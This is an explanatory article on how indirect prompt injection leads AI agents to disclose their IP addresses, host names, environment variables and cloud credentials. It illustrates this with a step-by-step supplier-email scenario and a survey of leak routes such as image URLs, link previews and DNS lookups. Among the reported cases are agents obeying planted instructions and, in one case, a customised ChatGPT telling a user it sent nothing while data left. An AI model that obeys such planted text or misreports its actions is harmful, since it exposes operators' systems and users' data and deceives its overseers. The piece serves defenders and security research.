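# Injected instructions that make AI agents reveal their IP addresses and system information

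## What it means for an agent to leak its address and system details

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. These tools can fetch a web page, run a command or send an email. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, who can plant instructions for it in a web page, an email or a forum post. If the model follows those instructions, the agent may reveal facts about the computer it runs on, such as its name, operating system or IP address (the number that identifies a machine on a network). These facts are less sensitive than passwords or customer records. They matter mostly because they help an attacker prepare a further attack, by showing where the machine is and roughly what software to try to break.

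In this example, an invented company rents a server from a cloud provider and runs an agent on it that answers emails from suppliers, mostly about unpaid invoices. The agent has three tools, all of which run on the server: one fetches web pages, one runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and one sends email. The server's public address is 203.0.113.25, its private address is 10.0.4.17, and its host name, the label its administrators gave it, is billing-prod-02. No real machine has that public address, which comes from one of three blocks that *IPv4 Address Blocks Reserved for Documentation* (Arkko, Cotton and Vegoda, 2010) lists as reserved for written examples.

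### The loop

The model in an AI agent only reads and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the tools, runs them and returns the results. As Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *How tool use works*, puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." When a task requires a web page, the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request containing the name of a tool and its arguments. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer instead of another call.

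Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, point out that the harness acts with the user's privileges, but the model chooses the file names, commands and web addresses it acts on. Anyone who can influence those choices can therefore use the user's privileges. The shell is the broadest of the usual tools, because an unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets or install software. An agent that follows a stranger's text acts on it, whereas a chatbot without tools only produces a bad answer. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that every design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also gives attackers more to attack.

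A website records the address of whichever machine contacts it, so the address it gets depends on where the agent's tool runs. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and web fetch, on its own servers, while the developer's code runs the rest. If Anthropic's servers fetch a page, the site gets an address belonging to Anthropic's systems, which reveals nothing about the developer's machine. If the developer's code fetches the page, as in the supplier example, the site gets the developer's address. Anthropic says the vast majority of tool calls go to tools that developers define and run themselves.

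### Why a model can follow a stranger's text

In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text that a model processes, so that the model departs from its intended task. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) makes the usual distinction between direct prompt injection, where the malicious instruction is in the user's own prompt, and indirect prompt injection, where it is in an outside source that the system reads, such as an email or a web page. The indirect attacker cannot change the agent's code or standing instructions and, according to *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), never interacts with the model directly. The attacker only needs to put text where the agent will later read it.

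Injection through email counts as indirect, even though the attacker in a sense writes to the agent that answers it. The company directs the agent, and a supplier's message is material for the agent to work on. The sender has no authority over the server, whatever the message contains. Anyone who knows the mailbox address can mount the attack.

Older software has ways to prevent this sort of confusion. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how operating systems put code in memory that programs can execute but not overwrite, and data in memory that they can overwrite but not execute, so that untrusted data cannot run as code. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers prevent this in a similar way, with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and treat whatever the visitor types as a value.

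Language models have no firm boundary between instructions and data. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes that everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens" (tokens are the word fragments that models process). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that a model doesn't distinguish between data and instructions at all and only predicts the next token. Developers may therefore never be able to fix prompt injection as they fixed SQL injection, according to the post. It recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using privileges they don't have themselves.

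Developers tag each stretch of text with its source (the operator, the user, or a tool) and train models to give those sources different weight. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how these tags affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different tags and trained small classifiers to identify the tag from that activity. Because the words were the same each time, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They succeeded, so the model does make some distinction between differently tagged text.

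Ye and colleagues put text that read like a user's message inside the tag for tool output, roughly where a planted instruction in a fetched page would appear. For one model, the classifiers rated that text 87.6% user and only 9.3% tool. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. A planted instruction that sounds like the user can therefore gain some of the user's authority. Such attacks are still far from certain to succeed, and how often they work against current agents is a separate question.

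An agent can reveal its address even if it perfectly separates instructions from data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that hostile data can still end up in the arguments of a tool call when the agent follows no outside instruction. Suppose a company has told its agent to check any invoice that a supplier links to, and an attacker sends a link. When the agent opens it, the attacker's server receives a connection, even though nobody has injected an instruction.

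### Addresses and system information

Other machines can reach a public IP address over the internet. A private address works only inside a local network, and unrelated networks reuse the same private ranges, so thousands of machines may have the address 10.0.4.17. An outsider who learns a private address cannot connect to it, but the address is useful to someone who already has some access to the network and wants to know its layout.

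Machines with private addresses reach the internet through network address translation (NAT). *Traditional IP Network Address Translator (Traditional NAT)* (Srisuresh and Egevang, 2001) gives the example of an office where many computers share one public address. A computer at 10.0.0.10 opens a connection from port 3017 (a port is a number that distinguishes one connection on a machine from another). The router replaces this address and port with its own public address, 138.76.28.4, and a free port, 1024, before it forwards the packet. It reverses the substitution when the reply arrives. The computer's settings don't need to change, and the site it contacts receives only the router's address.

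What an outsider learns from a source address, the address that a server records as the origin of a connection, depends on the network. If an agent runs on a laptop in an office of fifty people, the source address is the one the whole office shares. A rented server often has a public address to itself. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance IP addressing*, Amazon's cloud service by default gives a new server its own public address in the ready-made network, but not in a network that the customer has set up separately. A server without a public address can still connect to the internet through a shared gateway, and websites then log the gateway's address.

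Some of these details also stay accurate longer than others. When a customer stops an AWS server, AWS takes back its ordinary public address and assigns a new one at the next start, unless the customer has arranged a fixed address. The private address stays the same. Servers that answer email tend to run for months, however. A draft on address privacy at the IETF, which develops the internet's technical standards, describes IP addresses as "usually a relatively stable identifier of a request's origin".

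A cloud server generally does not have its own public address in its network settings. According to AWS's *Manage the IPv4 addresses for your EC2 instances* (2025), the provider maps the public address to the private one outside the machine, so the standard commands for listing network settings do not display it. On billing-prod-02, such a command returns the private address, 10.0.4.17. To find the public address, 203.0.113.25, the agent would have to query the metadata service, an internal address that returns details of the machine, or contact an outside site that reports a visitor's address.

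System information is a looser term. MITRE's *System Information Discovery*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, covers details of the operating system and hardware, including version, patches, service packs and processor architecture. According to MITRE, attackers collect these details to decide what to do next, including whether to infect a machine fully. It makes sense for someone who runs an agent to count the host name, user account and configuration settings as well, because a few shell commands will return all of this information. Even a host name such as billing-prod-02 suggests a live system that handles money and at least one other machine like it.

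### Disclosure by connecting and disclosure by content

An agent can give these details away in two ways. The first is disclosure by connecting, in which making a request is enough. A connection carries a source address so that the other side can reply, so a server under the attacker's control has the agent's public address as soon as the agent contacts it. The address does not have to appear in the model's context or output, and on a typical cloud server the network settings do not show it.

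Disclosure by content happens when the agent reads a detail and then puts it into a request, a message or a post. Host names, operating system versions and private addresses mostly leak this way. The public address can too, if the agent has looked it up.

An agent that browses the web discloses its source address to every site it visits. This usually concerns no one, because an ordinary site's log doesn't show whose agent it was. With a planted link, the attacker chooses the destination and can make the link unique to one email, so a visit connects the address to the agent that handles that mailbox.

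Willison's "lethal trifecta", the best-known rule of thumb for agent security, does not cover this case. The trifecta consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into fetching private data and sending it out, so Willison advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination. Disclosure by connecting requires only the last two. If the supplier agent lost its shell, files and mail archive, and kept only one incoming message and the fetch tool, it would have no private data to steal, but it would still reveal its IP address, 203.0.113.25, if it opened an attacker's link.

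Willison's trifecta reasonably leaves out the source address, because it is about stolen data and the address is a property of the connection. But an operator who uses the three conditions as a checklist and finds no private data could reasonably conclude that the agent has nothing to leak. Disclosure by content does need all three conditions, but the operator may read "private data" too narrowly, as customer records and correspondence, and overlook the system details that an agent with a shell can read even on an otherwise empty server.

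### One planted instruction, step by step

An attacker posing as a supplier writes to the company's mailbox with a normal question about an overdue invoice. Below the question, the attacker poses as the company's IT staff and tells the assistant to open a certain page, then include the server's name and network settings in its reply, supposedly to sort out a delivery fault. Suppose the assistant follows all of these instructions.

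1. The harness sends the model a single body of text containing the company's instructions, the descriptions of the three tools, and the email with the attacker's paragraph inside it.
2. The model outputs a tool call to fetch the attacker's page. So far this is only text, and nothing has gone to the attacker.
3. The harness runs the call. A packet sets out from 10.0.4.17, the cloud provider's network changes the source to 203.0.113.25, and the attacker's web server logs that address with the time. Disclosure by connecting is now complete. It makes no difference what the page contains, or whether there is a page.
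4. The harness adds the result to the conversation. If the attacker did put text on the page, the model now reads that as well, which gives the attacker a second attempt at steering it.
5. The model outputs a call to the shell for the host name and network settings. The harness runs the command and returns billing-prod-02 and 10.0.4.17. Both details are now in the conversation, but the attacker has neither.
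6. The model outputs a call to send a reply that answers the invoice question and includes the two details. The harness sends it, and disclosure by content is complete.
7. The model outputs a closing line with no tool call, and the loop ends.

The harness worked as its developers intended at every step. The attacker obtained the public address in step 3 and the host name and private address in step 6. If the model had refused to run the shell command in step 5, the attacker would not have obtained the host name or private address, but the public address would already have been in the attacker's log.

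## List what the agent could reveal and what it is worth to an attacker

The attacker in the supplier example obtained a public address, a private address and a host name. An agent with a shell can reveal much more, including information far more valuable than an address. The table lists what could leak from billing-prod-02, most valuable first. A "secret" is something an attacker can use at once, such as a password. A "planning" item only helps the attacker choose or prepare an attack.

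| Item | What exposes it | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud credentials from the metadata service | Shell, sometimes the fetch tool | Secret |
| Environment variables | Shell | Secret if they contain keys, otherwise planning |
| Public source address | Any tool that connects from the server | Planning |
| Operating system and version | Shell | Planning |
| Installed software and versions | Shell | Planning |
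| Model, harness and list of tools | The model's own answers, sometimes request headers | Planning |
| User name | Shell | Planning |
| File paths | Shell | Planning, mostly for the names in them |
| Host name | Shell | Planning, but weak |
| Request headers | Fetch tool | Harmless, unless they name an outdated program |
| Private address | Shell | Harmless until the attacker is inside the network |

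The order would differ for other agents. For someone who runs an agent at home under a pseudonym, the public address might come second.

### Keys in settings and files

Environment variables are named settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Developers often use them to store API keys, which are passwords that one program uses to log in to another, so that the keys stay out of the code. A single shell command lists all the variables.

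Agents tend to hold many credentials. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, needs keys for the language model, passwords for the user's accounts and access to local files, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Some of these credentials are in its settings file. mint.security's *When AI Agents Browse Unprotected*, an audit of a February 2026 version, found that OpenClaw's file-reading tool could by default open any path, including that file. Removing shell access from such an agent would therefore not protect the keys stored there.

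Thieves use stolen keys quickly. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers with fake AWS credentials that raise an alarm when someone tries them. In one visit, a machine in Tokyo took seventeen sets of credentials, and within ten seconds someone was trying them on Amazon's service for running AI models. The script that took them also requested the settings files of several AI coding tools. It collected the files from web servers rather than by tricking agents, but a key that leaks through an agent's email is worth just as much to an attacker.

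### How the metadata service works

On AWS, the metadata service has the address 169.254.169.254, which normally only software on the server itself can reach. A program can send an HTTP request for a path, without a password, and receive a detail such as the server's region.

The metadata service can also return credentials if an administrator has given the server a role, which is a set of permissions, such as permission to read a company's stored files. Programs on the server get temporary keys to that role from the service, so the administrator doesn't have to store a permanent key on the machine. The keys generally work from other machines too, until they expire some hours later. If billing-prod-02 has a role that can read every invoice the company has stored, an attacker with its keys could download the invoices without accessing the server again.

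AWS has two versions of the service. Version 1 answers an ordinary web request, so an agent's fetch tool can read the credentials if the harness lets it open internal addresses. In version 2, a program must first send a PUT request to obtain a token and include that token in a header of every later request. A tool that can only fetch pages can't do this, but an agent with a shell can, so requiring version 2 does little to protect an agent like the one on billing-prod-02.

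### Details that help to plan an attack

A version number can become more valuable to an attacker within hours. OpenSSH is the program that most Linux servers use for remote logins. In November 2026 its developers fixed a flaw, nicknamed SSHole, that let an attacker use an oversized password to log in to accounts that were supposed to refuse passwords. The flaw affected only certain kinds of Linux, such as Alpine. GreyNoise's *SSHole (CVE-2026-123158) Activity 2026* (2026) reports that the fix became public at 09:00 UTC on 5 November, working attack code appeared at 13:16, and the first possible attack reached one of GreyNoise's decoys at 17:07.

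Suppose billing-prod-02 runs Alpine, and its agent mentioned this in an email in October. On 4 November, the detail would have been worth very little to an attacker. On 5 November, it would have put the server on a short list of machines to try first, and the company would have had perhaps a few hours to install the fix. An OpenSSH server sends its version to anyone who connects but doesn't always reveal the operating system, so the attacker would have learned something new from the email. As of 6 November, GreyNoise had confirmed no successful break-ins on its decoys.

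The attacker would also need an account to log in to, so a user name helps. Uphill Security's *Harvesting SSH Credentials* (2026) reports that attackers tried 12,238 different user names on 15 decoy servers in a month. Someone who knows a real user name can skip that part of the guessing. File paths often reveal the user name, because a user's files are usually in a folder with that name. They may also reveal the names of customers or projects.

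Installed software matters for the same reason as the operating system. For example, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the internet-scanning company Censys found nearly 114,000 copies of n8n, a program for automating office tasks, reachable from the internet. About 77,000 of them were versions with at least one recently disclosed critical flaw.

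An attacker who knows the version of an agent's harness can look up which security advisories still apply to it. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) reports that researchers filed 470 advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The version can also help an attacker choose how to deliver an injection. mint.security found that OpenClaw put a warning around pages that its fetch tool retrieved, but not around the same text when the agent retrieved it with a shell command. An attacker who knew this would try to get the agent to retrieve the page with a shell command. An attacker may also be able to find out what an agent can do just by asking it. MITRE's *Discover AI Agent Configuration* gives the example "What tools do you have access to?" Defenders can make similar inferences about an attacker's agent.

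An attacker can get request headers, the lines of information that accompany a web request, without injecting a question. The user agent header usually identifies the program making the request and sometimes its version and operating system. MITRE's *Gather Victim Host Information* notes that attackers may read this header and serve malware only to the systems they are targeting. The header is not very reliable evidence, because anyone can forge it. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek* describes scanners that look for leaked passwords while disguised as AI companies' web crawlers.

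Most of these details are worth more to an attacker together than separately. A researcher at the security company Tenable joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and posted requests for simple information about the computers they ran on. *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* reports "minimal success", but the researcher did get some information, and other agents were discussing their hardware and software anyway. The researcher considered none of it particularly sensitive on its own, but someone could combine it with the first names and hobbies that agents also revealed.

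Combining details takes work, which may have protected small targets until now. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) describes 15 tools that use language models to gather information about vulnerable systems and break into them with little human involvement. Tools like these could make it worth an attacker's effort to follow up a host name and a version number from a small company's invoice mailbox.

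### What an attacker does with an address

An IP address gives a rough location. Public records show which organisation holds a block of addresses, and commercial databases estimate where it uses them. MITRE says an address can also indicate a victim's size, its internet provider and where it hosts its systems. In the supplier example, the attacker would learn the name of the cloud provider and probably the region of the data centre, but not where the company's office is. The IP address of a home connection typically indicates an internet provider and a city or district, but not the street address, which the provider keeps in its customer records.

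The records are less useful on mobile networks. In Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), about 70% of the industrial equipment reachable from the internet is on consumer and mobile networks. On mobile networks, the registration often names the telecoms company instead of the equipment's operator, so researchers who want to warn the owner may have no reliable way to identify them, and an attacker has the same difficulty.

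A more serious use of the address is to scan it, by trying to connect to many of its ports and seeing which programs answer. Such a scan can find, for example, OpenClaw's control panel, which runs in the browser. By default only the machine itself can open the panel, but many owners have made theirs reachable from outside. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 of these panels on 31 January 2026. By July the number had passed 54,000, according to Sabin.

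Most of the panels that Censys saw in January still required a token, which works like a password, so these counts don't show how many an attacker could get into. But MITRE (2026) describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed panels that month, read credentials for connected applications in the settings file, and gained full control of the container (the isolated environment where the agent ran) by typing requests into the chat. If an attacker knows that an address belongs to an OpenClaw user, the control panel is an obvious place to start.

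An address can also link identities. Suppose one person runs two agents at home that post on a forum under unrelated names. If an attacker sends each agent a different link and both visits come from the same address within an hour, the two names probably belong to the same household. The inference would be much weaker for an office of fifty people, or for a mobile network where thousands of customers may share an address.

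Finally, the attacker can flood the address with more traffic than the connection can carry, even if no program there has a flaw. Large cloud providers can absorb a lot of unwanted traffic, but a home connection can't, so the agent and the whole household would lose internet access.

### Whether an IP address is a secret at all

What the agent reveals can still matter, even though every website it visits sees its IP address and attackers can find servers without a leak. Someone will scan billing-prod-02 even if its agent never opens a malicious link. Uphill Security set up 15 decoys solely to attract attacks, and they received 1.53 million login attempts in July 2026, or roughly 100,000 each.

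The objection is correct for some agents. If Anthropic's servers do the fetching, the attacker can't use the address to find the customer, and Anthropic would have to handle any flooding or scanning of it. An operator whose agent connects only this way can ignore the source address and concentrate on what the agent might write in its messages.

The objection is partly right for a server like billing-prod-02. Its address was never hidden, and scanners had probably found it already. But they didn't know who owned it, and a planted link reveals that. Knowing the owner makes little difference to criminals who attack every server they can find, but it helps an attacker targeting this company.

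The objection doesn't hold for an agent on a home computer. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* describes OpenClaw as software that runs on the owner's machine and, when connected to Moltbook, reads new posts unsupervised every 30 minutes to four hours. An attacker who posts a link there could collect the home IP addresses of people who know each other only by their agents' names.

It also fails for a server whose address the owner has hidden. Many companies put their website behind a protection service such as Cloudflare and keep the server's own address secret. Visitors connect to Cloudflare, which filters out attacks and forwards the remaining traffic to the server. If an agent on that server opens a link directly, the request comes from the hidden address. An attacker can then flood the server without going through the filter.

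OpenClaw users could make a similar mistake. Censys notes that many of them reportedly reach their control panel through a Cloudflare tunnel to avoid exposing it to the internet. The tunnel protects the panel from scans but doesn't hide the IP address on the agent's outgoing requests.

### How MITRE classifies these leaks

Security teams often describe incidents using technique numbers from two catalogues by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. *ATT&CK* covers attacks on computer systems in general, and *ATLAS* covers attacks on AI systems. ATT&CK has been at version 20 since 13 October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The table matches events in the supplier example, and a few that could have followed, to entries in these catalogues.

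| Event | Technique | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the planted instruction | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | ATLAS AML.T0051.001 |
| The attacker's server logs 203.0.113.25 | Gather Victim Network Information: IP Addresses | ATT&CK T1590.005 |
| The attacker reads the operating system from a request header | Gather Victim Host Information | ATT&CK T1592 |
| The agent looks up the operating system and version | System Information Discovery | ATT&CK T1082 |
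| The agent lists the network settings | System Network Configuration Discovery | ATT&CK T1016 |
| The agent requests keys from the metadata service | Unsecured Credentials: Cloud Instance Metadata API | ATT&CK T1552.005 |
| The agent describes its tools | Discover AI Agent Configuration | ATLAS AML.T0084 |
| The agent searches the mail archive for passwords | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | ATLAS AML.T0098 |
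| The agent emails the details to the attacker | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | ATLAS AML.T0086 |

ATT&CK separates reconnaissance, which attackers do before they break in, from discovery, which they do once they have access to a system. When a prompt injection makes an agent look up its host name and network settings, the commands run inside the server, as in discovery, but the attacker is still outside, as in reconnaissance, and may never have had an account there. A security team that finds these commands in its logs could reasonably suspect an intruder on the machine, when the agent was actually following instructions in an email.

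Disclosure that occurs when an agent simply connects to a server is harder to classify in ATLAS. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers attacks that make an agent encode data in the inputs of a tool that can write, such as email, but an agent that only opens a link hasn't written or encoded any data. The ATT&CK entry on IP addresses fits better. It includes a real case in which a group known as Magic Hound recorded the IP addresses of people who visited its phishing sites.

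An operator can restrict the request that reveals an agent's address, because the request starts on the operator's own machine. MITRE says that preventive controls can't easily stop attackers from gathering addresses, since most of the gathering happens outside the victim's systems, but that is too pessimistic for agents.

### When an IP address is personal data in EU law

EU data protection law applies to information about an identifiable living person. A server's IP address that leads only to a company is therefore not normally personal data. The IP address of someone's home connection may be, depending on who holds it and what else they can find out.

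The leading case on whether IP addresses are personal data is *Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2016. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal websites storing their visitors' IP addresses. The addresses were dynamic, so a visitor could get a new one with each connection. Only the internet provider knew which customer had which address when. The court ruled that a dynamic address is still personal data for a website operator that has legal means to identify the visitor with the provider's help. German law appeared to offer such means, for example by letting operators go to the authorities after a cyberattack. The ruling excludes cases where identification is illegal or would take disproportionate effort.

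In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, an EU banking authority, the Single Resolution Board, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank. It replaced their names with codes before passing the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court of Justice held that such data is not automatically personal data for everyone who receives it, because a recipient may have no reasonable way to identify the people concerned. But the Board could identify them, and it had to tell them who would receive their data even if the recipient could not identify them.

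The cases did not involve AI agents, but their reasoning applies fairly directly. Suppose a company runs an agent on an employee's home computer, and the agent opens an attacker's link, revealing the computer's IP address. The company knows whose computer it is, so the address is personal data for the company. It would be risky to assume that data protection law doesn't cover the leak just because the attacker has only the address. The details leaked from billing-prod-02 are unlikely to be personal data unless they include a user name or file path with somebody's name in it.

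## Find the routes by which the information can leave

In the supplier example, the attacker got the public address from a web request and the other details from an email. Most agents can also send information out in other ways, some of which don't look like sending anything. If an operator removes the fetch tool from billing-prod-02, the agent may still leak information by putting images in its replies or looking up domain names in the shell.

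The attacker's server may also receive a connection from a machine other than the agent's. Suppose the company's bookkeeper reads the agent's summaries in a chat window, and one summary contains an image hosted on the attacker's server. The bookkeeper's browser loads the image, so the attacker gets the IP address of the bookkeeper's computer. The attacker learns about billing-prod-02 only if the agent has written information about it into the image's web address.

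The table lists the address an attacker would normally get by each route. A resolver is a server that looks up domain names for other machines. The harness log, if the harness keeps one, records the agent's tool calls.

| Route | What triggers it | Click needed? | Whose address the attacker gets | What it can carry | Where the operator can find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page fetch | A tool call | No | The agent's server, or the AI provider's if the provider does the fetching | Thousands of characters | Harness log, network log |
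| Link with data in it | Someone opens the link | Yes | That person's device | Thousands of characters | Text of the reply, browser history |
| Image in a reply | The user's app displays the reply | No | The user's device, unless the app company fetches images itself | Thousands of characters | Text of the reply |
| Link preview | The agent posts a link in a chat app | No | Usually the chat company's server | Thousands of characters | Chat history |
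| Domain-name lookup | Any command or tool that uses the name | No | The resolver | About 250 characters per lookup | Resolver's log |
| Email | A tool call | No | The mail company's server, sometimes also the agent's | Whole files | Sent mail, harness log |
| Public post | A tool call | No | Nobody's, unless the attacker runs the site | Whole pages | The post, harness log |
| Search query | A tool call | No | Nobody's, unless the attacker runs the search service | A few sentences | Harness log |
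| Software download | A shell command | No | The agent's server | Anything the downloaded program can read | Harness log, network log |
| Second agent or browser | An instruction from the first agent | No | The machine that the second one runs on | Whatever the second one can send | The second one's own log |

Only one of these routes needs a click, so teaching staff not to open suspicious links does little to protect an agent.

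### Page fetches and links

When an agent fetches a page, the site's server records the full URL and the public IP address the request came from. An attacker who runs the server can accept any text after the domain name, and so can plant an instruction for the agent to add its host name to the end of a link. A single fetch can then give the attacker both the IP address and the host name, so the attacker in the supplier example didn't need the email.

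PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a test of Rovo, Atlassian's agent that works with its task tracker Jira and its document system Confluence. PromptArmor, a security company, hid instructions in a file, uploaded it to Rovo and asked for help organising tasks. Rovo copied tickets and documents into a web address and opened the address without asking for approval.

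Turning off web search for the whole organisation did not stop the leak from Rovo, because the setting removed the search tool but left the tool that opens the results. When the user reopened the chat later, it showed Rovo's suggested changes to the tasks but no trace of the request. An operator has to check which tools a setting removes, and can't rely on the chat history to find a leak. PromptArmor told Atlassian about the flaw on 23 May and published its findings more than two months later, when Rovo was still vulnerable.

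Rovo is a hosted service, so the address in the attacker's log was probably Atlassian's. The attack would have exposed the customer's documents but not its address. The fetch tool on billing-prod-02 runs on the server itself, so the same attack there would reveal both.

If an agent has no tool that opens pages, an attacker can still make it write a link containing the data and hope that the user clicks it. The request then comes from the user's device. Images and link previews are riskier because software opens the web address without a click.

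### Images in a reply

Many chat apps display replies written in Markdown, a simple way of formatting text. If a reply contains the Markdown for an image, the app requests the image as soon as it displays the reply. Because the agent only has to write text, its harness log will contain no network command, although the reply includes the image's web address.

In *Faking the Pipeline*, Odson and Morris (2026) tested injected instructions on Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in AI agent. They disguised the instructions as the log of a failed software build, with steps for repairing it, and put them in the title of an otherwise empty web page. The agent listed the computer's environment variables, found an API key among them and displayed an image whose web address contained the key. On Windows, the list normally also includes the computer's name and the user name.

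Antigravity first asked for approval to generate a "visual debug token", but didn't mention the command or the destination. Odson and Morris argue that an approval request protects the user only if it includes both. Their test somewhat favored the attacker, since the user had told Antigravity to do what the page said. An agent that comes across the same page during other work might be less likely to follow its instructions.

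Antigravity's chat and shell commands both run on the developer's computer, so the image request reveals the IP address of the same machine that the agent can read. When an agent runs on a rented server, the user's chat runs on a different machine. If the bookkeeper works from home, an image in a summary reveals the bookkeeper's home IP address, which the company may not have considered when it assessed the server.

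An app company can avoid this by fetching images through its own servers. Slack does so for images that people post in its channels, partly to hide information that a browser might pass on about the team or project. The attacker then gets Slack's IP address instead of the reader's, but still receives any data in the image's URL.

A more complete remedy is to stop the app from loading images from unknown sites. GitHub did this for Copilot Chat in 2024, according to Willison, who by then had recorded the same flaw in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q and several other products. Anthropic fixed a version of it in Claude's iPhone app that December. New products can still have the flaw. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes image leaks that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported to the makers of Windsurf, a code editor,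 in May 2025. Google licensed Windsurf's code and released its own editor, Antigravity, that November with the same flaw.

### Link previews in chat apps

When someone posts a link in a chat app, the app often displays the page's title and a picture. A machine has to open the link to get them. Mysk's *Link Previews* (2020) reports tests of which machine does this in popular apps.

In iMessage, Signal, Viber and WhatsApp, the sender's device opened the link. In Slack, Discord, Zoom and several others, a server belonging to the app company opened it. Two apps opened the link on the receiver's device before the receiver tapped anything, so anyone could find out a user's IP address by sending them a link. One of the two was Reddit's chat, according to SecurityWeek, and Reddit released a fix.

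Link previews can still expose a user's IP address when a server generates them. The messaging app LINE made previews on its own server, but the server passed the IP addresses of both sender and receiver to the linked site. LINE stopped this after Mysk reported it. These results are six years old, and any of the apps may have changed since.

Mysk considered previews made by the sender safe because it assumed that people trust the links they send. That assumption doesn't hold for an AI agent, because a stranger may have chosen the link. According to OpenClaw's *WhatsApp*, OpenClaw's gateway, which connects it to chat apps, holds the WhatsApp session itself. If the gateway makes previews as an ordinary WhatsApp sender does, the request for the linked page would come from the owner's machine, often a home computer. This is an inference from how the two programs work, and an owner could test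 it with a link to their own server.

Previews can also carry data. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* sets out the attack in steps:

1. An agent that talks to its user through a chat app reads a text containing a planted instruction.
2. The agent writes a link to the attacker's site, with private data at the end, and sends it to the user as part of its reply.
3. The chat app requests the link to make a preview.
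4. The attacker reads the data in the site's log.

The user doesn't have to click the link or even read the message for the data to leak. OpenClaw on Telegram leaked data this way in its default configuration. When PromptArmor turned off link previews in OpenClaw's settings file, the data no longer arrived. PromptArmor also set up a website where people can test their own combination of agent and chat app. The site's example log contains a name and an API key.

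PromptArmor showed that the route works, but not how often an agent would follow the planted instruction. Once the agent has posted the link, the leak requires no other failure. The preview works as normal, and the chat company has no particular reason to suspect the link.

Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, passes on Rehberger's advice that a program posting to Slack can similarly turn off link and media previews for its own messages. PromptArmor would like chat companies to also let people turn off previews for a particular channel, so that agents could have a safe one.

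In these cases, the attacker's log contains the chat company's IP address, not the agent's or its user's. The request headers also identify Slack's preview bot, so the attacker learns that the target uses Slack.

### Domain-name lookups

Before a program can connect to a site by name, it must get the site's IP address from a resolver, which the cloud provider or internet provider usually runs. If the resolver doesn't have the address, it queries the domain's name server. The owner of a domain chooses its name server, so the owner of example.com can run one that receives queries for any name ending in example.com, and can read the part before that ending. If the agent looks up billing-prod-02.example.com, the owner learns the host name billing-prod-02.

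The DNS lookup comes before the connection, so it can succeed even where a firewall blocks the connection. The attacker's name server normally receives the resolver's address, not the agent's. Some resolvers pass on part of the agent's address so that large sites can direct visitors to a nearby server, and the attacker may then learn roughly which network the agent is on.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how Rehberger used domain name lookups against Anthropic's coding agent in 2025. Claude Code runs on the developer's computer and requires approval for most shell commands, but it had a list of commands, presumed harmless, that it ran without approval. Rehberger gave Claude the list and asked which commands an attacker could abuse. Claude identified four network tools, all of which look up domain names.

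Rehberger then planted an instruction in a source code file. When Claude Code analysed the file, it read an API key from a settings file and used one of the four tools to look up a domain name that began with the key. Claude had refused when Rehberger asked for this directly, so he had to work on the wording of the instruction. The command that returns the user name was also on the list of harmless commands, so a developer's user name could have left the computer without any request for approval.

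One of the four tools was ping, which tests whether another machine is reachable. After the lookup, ping sends packets to the address it received. If the attacker's name server answers with the address of a machine the attacker controls, that machine gets the developer's IP address as well.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic reported it fixed on 6 June, in version 1.0.4. NIST's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, rates its severity at 7.1 out of 10 and attributes it to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". Anthropic has since forced users of the old versions to update.

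The same route has appeared in environments that are supposed to have no internet access. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how data could leave the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code, because OpenAI had blocked direct connections but not domain-name lookups. In one demonstration, a user gave laboratory results to a customised version of ChatGPT that posed as a doctor. The patient's name and the medical assessment went to Check Point's server, while ChatGPT told the user that it had not sent the file anywhere. Check Point also used the replies to lookups to send commands into the environment.

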